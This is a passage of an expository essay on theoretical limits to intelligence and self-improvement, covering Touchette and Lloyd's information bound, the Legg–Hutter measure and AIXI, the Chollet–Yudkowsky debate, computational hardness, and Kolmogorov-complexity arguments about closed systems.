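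One bit of observation therefore makes a difference of 3.48 bits from the same starting point. The theorem still holds, because its baseline is the best blind result from any start. Here that result is zero, which a blind agent achieves when only one hidden string is possible. The summary in Touchette and Lloyd that each observed bit yields at most one extra bit is true only relative to this baseline.

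The theorem also lets an observer infer a minimum amount of information that an agent is using, though this minimum can be well below the true amount. In a version of the game where a mismatch leaves the hidden string unchanged, no blind agent can remove more than 1 bit of entropy. *Proof Explained* considers a policy that lowers the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83, so it must have at least 1.17 bits of information about the string. The policy in fact observes four of the five digits.

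### One bit that unlocks hundreds

Wentworth asked how many extra bits of optimisation one bit of observation could unlock. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) uses the example of a lock to show that there is no limit. A panel of 1,000 lights is behind a lock that accepts either 0 or 1, depending on a coin toss. The agent submits one digit as a key, together with a setting for each light. If the key is right, the lights take those settings; otherwise they all go off.

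Wentworth asks how much someone could learn about the agent's goal by looking at the result. An agent that has seen the coin can produce any of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, so the lights can reveal 1,000 bits about its goal. A blind agent picks the wrong key half the time, and the lights then reveal almost nothing, so its average is about 500 bits. Seeing the coin therefore adds about 500 bits, and on a panel of a million lights it would add about half a million. Yudkowsky's measure gives the same averages if the agent wants one particular pattern with some lights on and is indifferent between all the others, and the reference measure makes every pattern equally likely.

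This result is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, which is about how predictable the final state is. A blind agent can make the lights completely predictable by asking for all of them to be off, since it gets that result whether or not the key is right. Seeing the coin lets the agent choose which pattern appears, but it can't make the lights any more predictable, so it adds nothing to the fall in entropy.

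The baseline matters too. Suppose the lights start out random and a wrong key leaves them unchanged. A blind agent can then remove 500 bits of entropy, and a sighted one can remove 1,000. But the theorem's baseline includes the case where the lock is always set to 0, and there a blind agent could also remove 1,000 bits. The bound is therefore 1,001 bits, and the sighted agent stays within it.

Most of the effect in this example comes from the lock, and dr s asked what else the agent needs for the lock to operate. The model treats the world as a single string of bits that changes by reversible rules, as physics seems to do at the smallest scale. Overwriting a bit would destroy information, so the lock has to swap bits instead. It also uses up "fuel", a stock of bits whose values are known in advance. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* states the general limit that,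 under reversible physics, an optimiser can lower the entropy of only part of the world. Yudkowsky had noted in *Measuring Optimization Power* that this is usually enough. Forcing an unknown switch into the right position may release a photon of waste heat, but the photon's state doesn't matter.

The agent also has to know how the lock works. In one version of the model, describing the rules takes four addresses for each bit the agent controls. If the world has about a million bits, each address takes 20 bits, so the agent needs to know 80 bits about the rules for every bit it controls. In the comments on *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, dr s said that the knowledge always exceeds the control when written out in full like this, but doubted that this was a general theorem because knowledge can be compressed. Someone who steals the password to an online game account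 can use everything in it without having read the game's source code, and "the lights copy whatever follows the right key" is a short rule however many lights there are.

### Agents with a narrow view

An agent that sees little of its environment may still be able to change a lot of it, depending on how the environment responds to its actions. Suppose the panel of twenty switches starts at random, and the agent can see only five of them and flip switches only one at a time. It can set those five as it wants, but the other fifteen stay random whatever it does. More intelligence wouldn't help, so the information claim is true of this panel. If we add a master switch that turns everything on, the agent can get the best outcome without seeing any of the twenty. If the master switch is behind a lock, the agent needs only the key.

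So we can't infer how much an agent can achieve from the number of bits it observes. On the panel of lights, one look at the coin is worth about 500 bits, while a look at any of the lights before they change is worth nothing. The agent also has to know which observation matters and what to do with it, and it may have got that knowledge from its designers or earlier experience. *Proof Explained* notes that information about the state of an environment isn't enough to control it, because the agent's actions must also suit how the environment changes.

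Limited observation is a more serious handicap when the environment keeps producing new uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd studied a chaotic system, in which small differences in position grow at every step. Suppose the range of places where the system might be doubles at every step, whichever action the agent takes. A blind agent then loses one bit of certainty per step. To keep the range from growing, an agent must take in at least one new bit per step. If its sensor delivers only half a bit, a faster processor won't stop the range from growing.

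## Whether an environment leaves anything better to do

An agent that can see its whole environment may still have no room to improve, because it may already be doing as well as possible. In tic-tac-toe, players can fill the nine squares in at most 9! = 362,880 orders, so a program can follow every line of play to its end and find a policy that never loses. Against an opponent who plays perfectly, even a far more intelligent player could do no better than draw.

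Chess has a perfect policy for the same reason, although no existing computer could finish the search for it. Hutter thought the universe might contain enough matter to build a computer that could, but probably not enough to build one that could do the same for Go. He added that it is easy to design a game that even a computer made from all the matter we could ever reach couldn't solve. Real players can get closer to perfect chess, but their limited computing power keeps them from reaching it. Knowing that a limit exists therefore doesn't help us much in judging how much better any of them could become.

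Outside games, a perfect policy is hard to define. In an earlier report, Hutter observed that unlimited computing power would make optimal chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody has defined those problems precisely. The Legg–Hutter measure, the formal version of "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", avoids this problem by averaging over every environment a computer could describe.

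### A ceiling on average performance

Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of a policy π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where

- the sum runs over all environments μ whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose rewards add up to no more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, in bits.
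- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the average. An environment whose program is ten bits longer counts for 1/1,024 as much.

There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter couldn't weight them equally. They gave simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess, which is a single environment with a small weight. A program that only records which actions have led to rewards, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments.

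AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined some years before, gets the highest score. It considers every environment consistent with what it has seen so far and gives simpler ones more weight. It works out the possible futures in each and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Even AIXI scores less than 1, because the average includes environments that give no reward whatever the agent does.

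No computer can run AIXI, since no general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. But programs can come as close to its score as we like. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that a program could store AIXI's first k actions in a table. Their version of the measure discounts the future, so if k is large enough, later rewards make almost no difference. Such a table exists mathematically, though there is no general method for filling it in. So for any program there is a better one, but the possible gains shrink towards zero as scores approach AIXI's.

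The agent that does best on average across environments may not do best in a particular one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car. A car with built-in knowledge of roads would drive much better than AIXI, which would have to learn about them from scratch, but the car would do worse in environments unrelated to driving.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the same gap with a game in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player wins the note by saying "yes" and loses it by saying "no", so an intelligent player soon says "yes" every time. But the questioner will shoot anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth note. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Only a player who already knows about the gun can work out the perfect policy for this game, whereas AIXI's score is an upper limit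 for agents that have to learn what environment they are in.

### Infinite scores and tiny advantages

A change of scale can turn a bounded score into one that goes to infinity. Hutter imagined a chess program whose intelligence, I, rises steadily with time until it reaches 1, which is perfect play. Measured as 1/(1 − I), the program's intelligence goes to infinity at the same moment. Chalmers had warned that an argument about growth can depend on the choice of scale.

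Suppose a chess player's score, I, is the share of their moves that are perfect. Then 1/(1 − I) is the average number of moves per mistake, which is 10 when I is 0.9, 100 when I is 0.99 and 1,000 when I is 0.999. It is infinite for a player who never makes a mistake, though that player is still only playing perfect chess. Hutter found the original scale more plausible, because a perfect player seems a thousand times more intelligent than one who scores 0.001, rather than infinitely more.

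A small difference on the original scale can mean a large difference in results, though. In games of forty moves, a player who scores 0.99 makes at least one mistake about a third of the time, and a player who scores 0.999 does so about 4 per cent of the time. If a player loses when only that player makes a mistake, and all other games are drawn, the stronger player wins about twelve games for every one it loses, although the two scores differ by only 0.009.

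Hutter raised this possibility for a society of agents close to AIXI. A tiny lead might decide which agent survives or gains power, just as a split second can decide a winner-take-all race. He admitted the analogy was weak. Still, the possibility means that an upper limit on intelligence scores doesn't imply a similar limit on what an agent can do to its rivals.

### An arbitrary choice of language

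Every Legg–Hutter score depends on the programming language, or "reference machine", used to measure program length. The choice hardly matters for the complexity of a long string, but a 20-bit change in an environment's complexity changes its weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

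Leike and Hutter proved that the choice of language can have a drastic effect. They constructed a language in which a very short program describes a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows one particular policy, but gives no reward ever again after the first departure from it. An AIXI that uses this language gives that world so much weight that it keeps to the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. If the policy is terrible, this AIXI's intelligence score is close to the minimum when measured with an ordinary language. Any policy that a computer can follow, even doing nothing, scores close to the maximum in some language.

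Such languages look contrived, but excluding them requires a definition of a natural one. We might insist on a language that translates easily into some standard language, but then we have to choose the standard. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily each can simulate the others. Leike and Hutter report that this failed because the calculation has no stable solution. Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, argues that complexity always depends on whatever interprets the description, such as a language or a piece of hardware. In his formalism, all behaviours are equally simple without an interpreter. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for weighting those environments.

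There is still a ceiling despite these objections, because every choice of language gives some highest score. It is much harder to say how far below it people are, since that depends on the language.

### Thinking faster and thinking better

The Legg–Hutter measure also ignores speed, because the environment waits for the agent to act before it responds. Two programs that always choose the same actions get the same score, even if one is a thousand times faster. Hutter asked whether the faster program is more intelligent, and argued that an explosion of speed need not be an explosion of intelligence.

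Suppose a program performs a million operations per second and receives one observation per second. If we make it a thousand times faster without changing its environment, it can perform a billion operations per observation. It receives no more information than before, so it receives a thousandth as much per operation. Its decisions will improve if it used to cut its calculations short, but not if it was already making the best possible use of each observation.

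Speeding up the world instead gives the program more information per action but less time to think about each piece. Hutter suspected that both kinds of speed-up eventually stop helping. If the agent and the world speed up together, their relative speed stays the same. People living in a simulation that ran faster and faster would notice only that the world outside seemed to slow down.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises an objection by Toby Walsh to the singularity, that a dog could not beat a decent human at chess however fast it thought. This is convincing because a dog has no method for choosing chess moves that extra time could improve. A program that searches lines of play has such a method, and would play perfectly with enough time. Hutter noted that many AI algorithms give better answers the longer they run, and concluded that the boundary between speed and intelligence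 is hard to draw.

If people were already close to the upper limit of intelligence, machines could surpass them only in speed and access to information. Humans could then record what the machines did, play it back slowly and understand it. Hutter thought this unlikely. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, not just faster, dogs are more intelligent than worms, and he knew of no good argument that this progression stops near humans. *Hutter on Singularity*, a response on the blog Overcoming Bias, described him as unsure whether anything could be much more intelligent than a human but sure that there was plenty of room for improvement overall. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* also accepts that there are real limits to prediction, but concludes that they hardly restrict what AI could achieve in practice.

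### Chollet and Yudkowsky on the importance of surroundings

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in 2017 that intelligence can't increase without limit because it is inseparable from its situation. He objected to the idea of a "brain in a jar" that can improve regardless of its body, upbringing and culture. Yudkowsky quoted and answered him at length in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published.

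Chollet's most general argument relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concluded that there is no general intelligence, only intelligence specialised for particular problems, such as being an octopus or being human.

Yudkowsky replied with an example about predicting coin tosses. If every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, the next toss is still fifty-fifty after a thousand heads in a row, and no method of prediction can help. But a world with patterns rewards some methods more than others. Laplace's rule of succession predicts heads with probability

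(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

after M heads and N tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, this gives about two thirds. The rule works for a coin with any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always predicts heads with probability 0.73. A person is more general still, because a person can notice that the tosses simply alternate between heads and tails. Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction that AIXI uses, would eventually find any pattern that a short program can produce. The theorem treats patternless worlds as no less important than ours, and Yudkowsky thought this made it irrelevant to AI. Humans can work on the Moon, where no human evolved, because the Moon follows many of the same regularities as the Earth.

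Chollet also argued that surroundings limit what a mind can become. A smart human who grew up in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape", and he saw no sign that modern people have more opportunities than they can use. He thought the bottleneck today is our environment, not our brains. Yudkowsky agreed that any mind needs some experience of its environment, but denied that it must need a lot. Human Go players had built up their knowledge over a vast number of games. AlphaGo Zero, a program given none of those games, surpassed the best human players after three days of playing against itself.

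This example shows that centuries of human practice had not come close to the best possible play in Go. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the world, because a computer can simulate Go completely and play at its own speed. Yudkowsky saw no sharp boundary between learning Go and learning to reason or do science, and said that nobody had shown him one.

In a third argument, Chollet wrote that if brains were the deciding factor, the people with the highest IQs would have taken over the world. Yudkowsky answered that human brains are too alike to show what very different minds could do. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's. Chollet's reasoning, applied to chimpanzees, would imply that humans can't reach the Moon, because the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets.

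Chollet also held that civilisation as a whole, not any individual, will create superhuman AI, and that such an AI will be no more able than a single person to build a better AI. But a group doesn't always outperform an individual. Yudkowsky cited a chess game in which the world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with guidance from four chess masters. People can share their thoughts only through slow channels such as speech, a limitation that an AI with more computing power inside one system might not have.

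Chollet gave reasons to expect a limit on intelligence, and Yudkowsky accepted that the speed of light and the supply of atoms will eventually stop any growth, but neither established how high the limit is. Yudkowsky objected to inferring "harmless" from "bounded", which he compared to saying that a supernova is safe because its temperature is finite.

### Problems that are hard for every computer

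Some problems become so much harder as they get bigger that extra computing power makes little difference. The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities, is a standard example. If a computer can check every route through at most 20 cities, one a million times faster could manage only 24.

Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold used such problems to argue that AI will have limited effects. The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, reconstructed the argument in steps:

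1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are hard in this sense.
2. Agents can solve hard tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger tasks than the others.
4. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small consequences in the long run.

Gwern's main objection to the first step is that the mathematical results usually concern exact answers in the worst case, while an approximate answer is often enough. Researchers have found a round trip through 1,904,711 cities around the world that is at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible one. An agent can also change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that steers badly can follow markings on the floor. Myhrvold cited chess and Go as successes for AI while arguing that hard mathematics would remain safe for people,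 but both games are computationally hard, and computers play them far better than humans.

The third step overlooks differences in speed and software between agents that face the same kind of difficulty. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, points out that machines would only need better shortcuts than ours to defeat humanity, not a quick solution to every hard problem.

Gwern disputes the last two steps, arguing that small advantages can be decisive and can build up. The ratings of the chess engine Komodo in 2016 and of Magnus Carlsen at his peak imply that Komodo would score about 94 per cent against him. If there were no draws, it would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Similarly, a human has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat, and although the returns to extra neurons seem to diminish over that range, humans have still reshaped the planet.

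Naam also applied the argument to self-improvement. Suppose a team with an intelligence of 1 builds an AI with an intelligence of 2, and the work needed to design an AI grows with the square of its intelligence. With the same time and hardware, the AI can do twice as much work as the team, so its successor has an intelligence of 2√2, or about 2.83. The next AI has an intelligence of about 3.36, and no later one exceeds 4.

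Gwern objected that models like Naam's hold computing resources fixed. If the hardware in the example also doubled with every generation, intelligence would go from 2 to 4 to 8 and keep doubling. The limit in Naam's model therefore comes from the supply of hardware as well as the difficulty of the problem. Even a series that stops at 4 ends with a machine four times as intelligent as the team that started it. Gwern's reply shows that computational hardness alone can't settle how intelligent an agent can become, but it doesn't show that the hardware will be available.

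### A world that is always bigger than the agent

In chess, a large enough computer could work out the best move in every position. Javed and Sutton's "big world hypothesis" (2024) is that real environments are too big for this. An agent in a big world doesn't have the capacity to learn the perfect policy, so it should keep adapting an approximate policy to its current situation. For example, a courier who can't memorise every street on a continent can still learn one district this week and a different one next week.

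*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) expresses this idea mathematically by making the agent part of its environment. It treats the environment as an unbounded computer that can run any program, and the agent as one program running in a finite part of it. AIXI, by contrast, stands outside its world and has unlimited computing power. In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers can often enlarge an agent until it has more capacity than its environment.

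Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours, but patterns of cells can carry out any computation. An agent made of cells has only as much memory as those cells can hold, so there are always some behaviours it can't produce. Adding cells helps, but the agent will always be smaller than the grid.

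But an agent that is smaller than its world may still have no way to do better. Legg and Hutter described a very complex environment that always gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so every policy is optimal, including doing nothing. Likewise, an agent on the infinite grid whose only goal is to avoid losing at tic-tac-toe can do as well as possible with a small program.

Lewandowski and colleagues therefore gave the agent a goal that becomes more demanding as the agent grows, which they call interactivity:

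interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero, because its future is simple to describe. An agent that acts at random also scores close to zero, because its past doesn't help describe its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from what came before. For example, an agent that recites from memory a thousand patternless digits it produced earlier would score about 3,322 bits. It has to store those digits, which illustrates why the highest possible score depends on the agent's capacity.

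Since Kolmogorov complexity can't be calculated, Lewandowski and colleagues used a practical version of the goal based on prediction errors. They proved that an agent pursuing it is limited by its capacity and, if it ever stops learning, does worse than it could. They then tested neural networks that could observe only their own actions. Deep networks with only linear layers sustained their interactivity, but standard nonlinear networks soon failed to. Adding layers to the linear networks raised their interactivity score a lot, and widening the layers raised it slightly.

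These results show that a finite agent can have a goal it will never exhaust, even if it can observe only itself. They don't show that people's goals, or those we might give to an AI, are like this. Reciting a thousand old digits gets a high interactivity score but may be of no use to anyone.

### Rivals that move the ceiling

An agent's environment includes the other agents, so its best policy depends on them. A tic-tac-toe player who never loses may still miss chances to beat a beginner, but there are no such chances against a perfect opponent. A rival that improves can therefore lower the best result an agent can achieve.

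An environment that contains a rival can also make further intelligence worth having. Suppose two contestants recite the digits of π, and whoever gets further wins a prize. If the rival can recite 100 digits, 101 are enough to win and knowing more is useless. If the rival then learns 1,000, winning takes 1,001. There is always a limit to how much ability is useful, but it rises whenever the rival improves.

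Hutter expected something similar in a virtual world whose inhabitants compete for computing power. Those who want more of it and are good at getting it will spread, while the others die out. The survivors face ever stronger competitors, so he thought the society would come to resemble one made up of AIXIs, limited only by its hardware. This conclusion depends on competition rewarding intelligence. Hutter noted that bacteria survive and multiply very well without intelligence, and that a world run as a single collective mind might develop quite differently.

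Chollet predicted that "antagonistic processes" would arise in response to any self-improving system and squash it. Yudkowsky replied that smart agents often find ways around such obstacles, and that the world economy has kept growing exponentially in spite of them. Competing with an opponent can make an agent more capable without bringing it closer to winning. If the two contestants each go from knowing a hundred digits of π to knowing a thousand, neither is any closer to the prize. AlphaGo Zero learned from this kind of competition by playing against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did.

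## Whether a closed system can become more capable

AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed the best human Go players, learned everything but the rules by playing against itself. During training it was in effect a closed system, one that receives no information from outside itself. But according to a well-known argument, no closed system can make itself much more intelligent.

### The argument from Kolmogorov complexity

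The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A closed, deterministic system can't raise its Kolmogorov complexity by more than a small constant.
2. Greater intelligence requires greater Kolmogorov complexity.
3. Therefore, a closed system can't become much more intelligent, and self-improvement needs information from outside.

Yudkowsky set out the argument in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008) to reject it. In 2023, the Twitter user atroyn used it to claim that recursive self-improvement is impossible. The post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes atroyn's version, which defines intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions from the available information. If a program could write a more intelligent successor, the original would already be a short description of that successor. Atroyn thought this was a contradiction, because a more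 intelligent program should need a longer description.

Premise 1 is correct. Suppose a program p writes another program, q. The instruction "run p and take what it writes" is then a complete description of q, so

K(q) ≤ K(p) + c

where c is the length of the instruction. A long chain of successors makes little difference. Describing the thousandth program in the chain takes only about ten more bits, because the description has to include the number 1,000.

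Yudkowsky's example is a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms, one estimate of how many have ever lived on Earth, and then prints the highest-scoring one. Although that organism may look far more intricate than its ancestors, its Kolmogorov complexity is no higher than the program's, because the program's rules for evolving and scoring organisms fully specify it.

The premise applies to a whole system but not to its parts, which can be more complex than the whole. Picking out an arbitrary organism from the simulation can take another 146 bits, enough to give each of the 10⁴⁴ organisms its own number. Yudkowsky suggested that the entire universe might have a complexity of only 500 bits, if the laws of physics are that long, while the Earth alone would have a much higher complexity because a description of it must also say where in the universe to find it.

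The system also has to be deterministic. If someone made a few million random changes to the simulated organisms, the complexity of the simulation would rise sharply, because an exact description would have to list the changes. Useful changes would add less complexity, because the description could give the rule for choosing them instead of listing them.

### Why more intelligence need not mean more complexity

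Premise 2 is much weaker. A program that stores a million coin tosses becomes about a million bits more complex, but no better at anything except reproducing them. A program can also become simpler and more intelligent at the same time. A commenter on the reply to atroyn compared two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred measurements and joins them with straight lines. The second stores the ball's starting position and velocity and the strength of the Moon's gravity, and calculates a parabola. The second program needs less data and makes better predictions.

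*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* makes the same point about reasoning in general. A short program can specify an ideal reasoner, because the program needs little more than a rule for weighing hypotheses and a way to approximate the calculations. Specifying a flawed reasoner can take a far longer program, because it must also describe all the reasoner's errors.

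Another commenter suggested a more charitable reading of atroyn, in which the original program is the shortest one that predicts as well as it does. Any program that predicts better must then be at least as long, so the original can't write a successor that needs many more bits. This argument is valid, but programs that people write are unlikely to be close to the shortest possible. Even the shortest program might work by improving itself before it gives its answer.

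A more mathematical version of premise 2 relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. No program can solve this problem for all programs. If a program solves it for every program up to a certain size, its own complexity can't be much less than that size. One might conclude that a system can solve larger cases by taking in outside information and so becoming more complex.

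Yudkowsky called this a non sequitur, because high complexity is necessary but not sufficient for solving large cases. He illustrated the point with Turing machines, idealised computers whose size is their number of internal states. He wrote that he would "drop dead of shock" if a machine with 500 states solved the halting problem for every machine with up to 50 states.

He also doubted that looking outside would help much with mathematics. A closed system with unlimited memory could write out every series of observations it might receive within a given number of steps, together with its own reaction to each. If one of these contained a brilliant proof, the system could find the proof without looking outside. The exception would be a signal that happened to give correct answers, such as a light in the sky that flashed whenever a program was going to halt. But a system couldn't confirm those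 answers without the ability it lacked, so it would have to be built to trust the light.

To show how little the complexity of a closed system limits its ability, Yudkowsky imagined a 400-bit program that simulates a universe. Over an extremely long time, life evolves there, develops science and spreads across galaxies. The whole civilisation has a complexity of 400 bits, much less than its programmer, because specifying a particular human brain takes far more than 400 bits. Yet the civilisation would be much better at mathematics than the programmer.

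Yudkowsky accepted that a self-improving mind with no senses would still face a limit, and shouldn't be able to do better at mathematics than a civilisation like ours. For example, it shouldn't be able to find the hundredth Busy Beaver number, which depends on how long a Turing machine with 100 states can run before it stops. He thought humanity would probably never find it either, even with infinite time and space.

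### Facts to deduce and facts to observe

Kolmogorov complexity also leaves out how long a program takes to run. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also taught itself chess, has almost the same complexity after one game of self-play as after 10²⁰ games. A commenter in the 2023 exchange pointed out that only the few characters specifying the number of games differ. But anyone who wants a strong opponent today will prefer the version that has already played the 10²⁰ games.

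A program with unlimited time can do whatever its successors can do, because it can write them and then run them. Yudkowsky rejected the conclusion that the program must be as intelligent as its successors, comparing it to the claim that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist. A single strand of RNA in a tidal pool might in some sense contain a future ecology, but the ecology can do far more than the strand in the same amount of time.

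The commenter who compared the two versions of AlphaZero listed several ways an AI could improve without becoming more complex. It could work out more of what follows from its existing knowledge, just as somebody who has learned the axioms of mathematics still has theorems to derive. It could rewrite its own code to run faster. It could make a million copies of itself that work together, or study data that it could already download but hasn't looked at. Downloading data or acquiring more computers would open the system, but a closed system could still improve its reasoning and its code.

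A closed system can't find out the result of a coin toss it hasn't observed, and the same commenter thought this was the truth behind atroyn's argument. No amount of reasoning will reveal how a hidden coin landed, so a more intelligent successor won't know either. Making many successors doesn't help. For twenty hidden coins, a program could write 1,048,576 successors, each believing a different combination of results. One would be right about every coin, but the program couldn't tell which without looking at the coins.

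The data processing inequality states this limit formally. Suppose W is a fact about the world, X is the data a system has about it, and Y is anything the system computes from X without further access to W. Then

I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

where I is the mutual information, as in Touchette and Lloyd's theorem. If the system's data contain no information about the coins, nothing it computes can contain any.

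The inequality doesn't limit what a system can learn about something with zero entropy. The millionth digit of π has zero entropy because it is fixed, however long it takes to calculate. The information claim therefore applies to hidden coins but not to consequences that a system could deduce. A self-improving AI may have to run a trial to learn how a particular new drug affects patients, but it can look for a faster algorithm without outside data.

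### Legg's theorem on powerful predictors

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg proved a result that supports a limited version of premise 2. He studied programs that read the beginning of an endless string of binary digits and predict the next one. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data, and considered only sequences that some program can generate.

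The theorem is that a predictor able to learn every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of at least about n bits. The proof builds a sequence that defeats a given predictor:

1. Ask the predictor for its first guess, and write down the opposite digit.
2. Show it that digit, ask for the next guess, and again write down the opposite. Continue in this way forever, so that the predictor is wrong every time.
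3. A program that generates this sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few instructions for reversing its guesses. The sequence is therefore hardly more complex than the predictor.
4. If the predictor can learn every sequence up to n bits, this one must have a complexity above n bits. The predictor's own complexity must then be above n bits too, apart from a small constant.

For example, suppose a predictor guesses 0 first and then always repeats the last digit it saw. The sequence that makes every guess wrong is 101010…, which is very simple because the predictor is simple.

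Legg also described a predictor that comes close to the minimum length. It needs about 1,021 bits plus a constant to learn every sequence that a program of up to 1,000 bits can generate. Most of those bits store the number of programs up to that length that generate endless sequences. The predictor runs all programs of up to 1,000 bits side by side until that number of them have produced enough digits, then uses one whose output matches the sequence so far to predict the next digit.

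Together with premise 1, the theorem does limit closed systems. A closed program with a complexity of a million bits can never write a predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to two million bits. No computable predictor can learn all computable sequences, because for each predictor there is a computable sequence it fails to learn. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) concluded in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* that there is no hope of a practical algorithm that can learn all computable data.

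Legg derived a further limit, which resembles Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It applies to any consistent system of axioms that can express statements such as "this predictor learns every sequence up to n bits". Above some value of n, none of these statements can be proved in the system, although infinitely many of them are true. If one of them could be proved for a large n, a program could search through all possible proofs until it found such a proof, and then print the predictor. The program would only have to contain the axioms and the number n, so it would be a short description of a predictor that can't have a short description.

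Legg estimated that this happens at an n of around 1,000. He inferred that mathematics can't be used to discover extremely powerful predictors, and that developing them must eventually rely mainly on experiment. A self-improving system could still come across such a predictor and use it, but couldn't prove how general the predictor was.

### Why the theorem does not settle the dispute

The theorem concerns predictors that can learn every sequence up to some complexity, but a useful AI doesn't need to learn them all. A very simple predictor can learn some extremely complex sequences. For example, a sequence of a million random bits followed only by zeros has a complexity of about a million bits, but a program that always guesses 0 makes no mistakes after the millionth bit.

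Sequences that require a complex predictor are extremely slow to generate. Legg proved that one short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, apart from a finite number of digits at the start. Hibbard, in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, compared this with the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe has performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations in its history, a number that 2ⁿ exceeds from around the 400th digit onwards. Hibbard concluded that the short predictor could learn any sequence our universe can generate.

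This predictor would take too long to run in our universe. After seeing n digits, it tries every program up to n bits long for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, which comes to about 10²⁴¹ steps at the 400th digit. So for any sequence we could ever meet, the obstacle is computing time, not the predictor's complexity. The theorem also treats two predictors as equal if both eventually learn the same sequences, even if one makes ten mistakes and the other makes ten billion, so it leaves out most of what we would call improvement.

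Limiting computing time doesn't make a universal predictor possible. Legg noted that his proof still works if complexity includes time, because reversing a guess takes almost no extra time. The LessWrong post *logical predictors cannot dominate their own complexity class* similarly shows that a predictor with a given time limit can't in general do as well as every other predictor with the same limit. So there will always be environments where some other predictor does better, but this doesn't prevent a predictor from improving in the environments it faces.

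Hibbard turned prediction into a contest between a predictor and an evader. The evader sees the predictor's guesses and tries to produce digits that don't match them. He proved that whichever side has enough computing power to simulate all its possible opponents will eventually win every round. He also ran experiments with simple programs that stored their opponent's behaviour in tables. A program's table grew when it won a round and shrank when it lost. Over a broad range of settings, one side ended up with all the memory and kept it.

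More frequent random choices made the contest stable. A player who chooses digits by tossing a fair coin wins half the rounds against any opponent, however powerful. But an opponent with enough computing power can beat a player whose digits only look random.

### Epiplexity

The usual measures of information can give low values to digits that look random. Suppose a generator turns a secret 256-bit number into a million binary digits. Their entropy is at most 256 bits, and their Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 256 bits plus the length of the generator, but without the secret number, no practical test can distinguish them from a million coin tosses. AlphaZero's trained program similarly has a low Kolmogorov complexity, because the rules of chess take a few hundred bytes and the training algorithm is short, yet its network contains tens of millions of learned numbers.

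Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a measure that takes the observer's limited computing time into account. Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is how much structure an observer with a given time limit can learn from data. To define it, they consider every program P that can calculate the probability of any possible dataset X within the time limit T. They choose the program P* that minimises

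|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data to somebody who has the program. The epiplexity is the length of P*. The bits it leaves unexplained are the time-bounded entropy, which is how random the data look to this observer.

Suppose a file contains a million binary digits. A ten-bit program that treats them as coin tosses leaves all million bits to specify. A 50,000-bit program that encodes some of the patterns leaves 700,000, for a total of 750,000 bits. If no program that runs within the time limit has a lower total, the file's epiplexity is 50,000 bits and its time-bounded entropy is 700,000 bits. A slower program might describe the file in fewer bits, so both numbers can change with the time limit.

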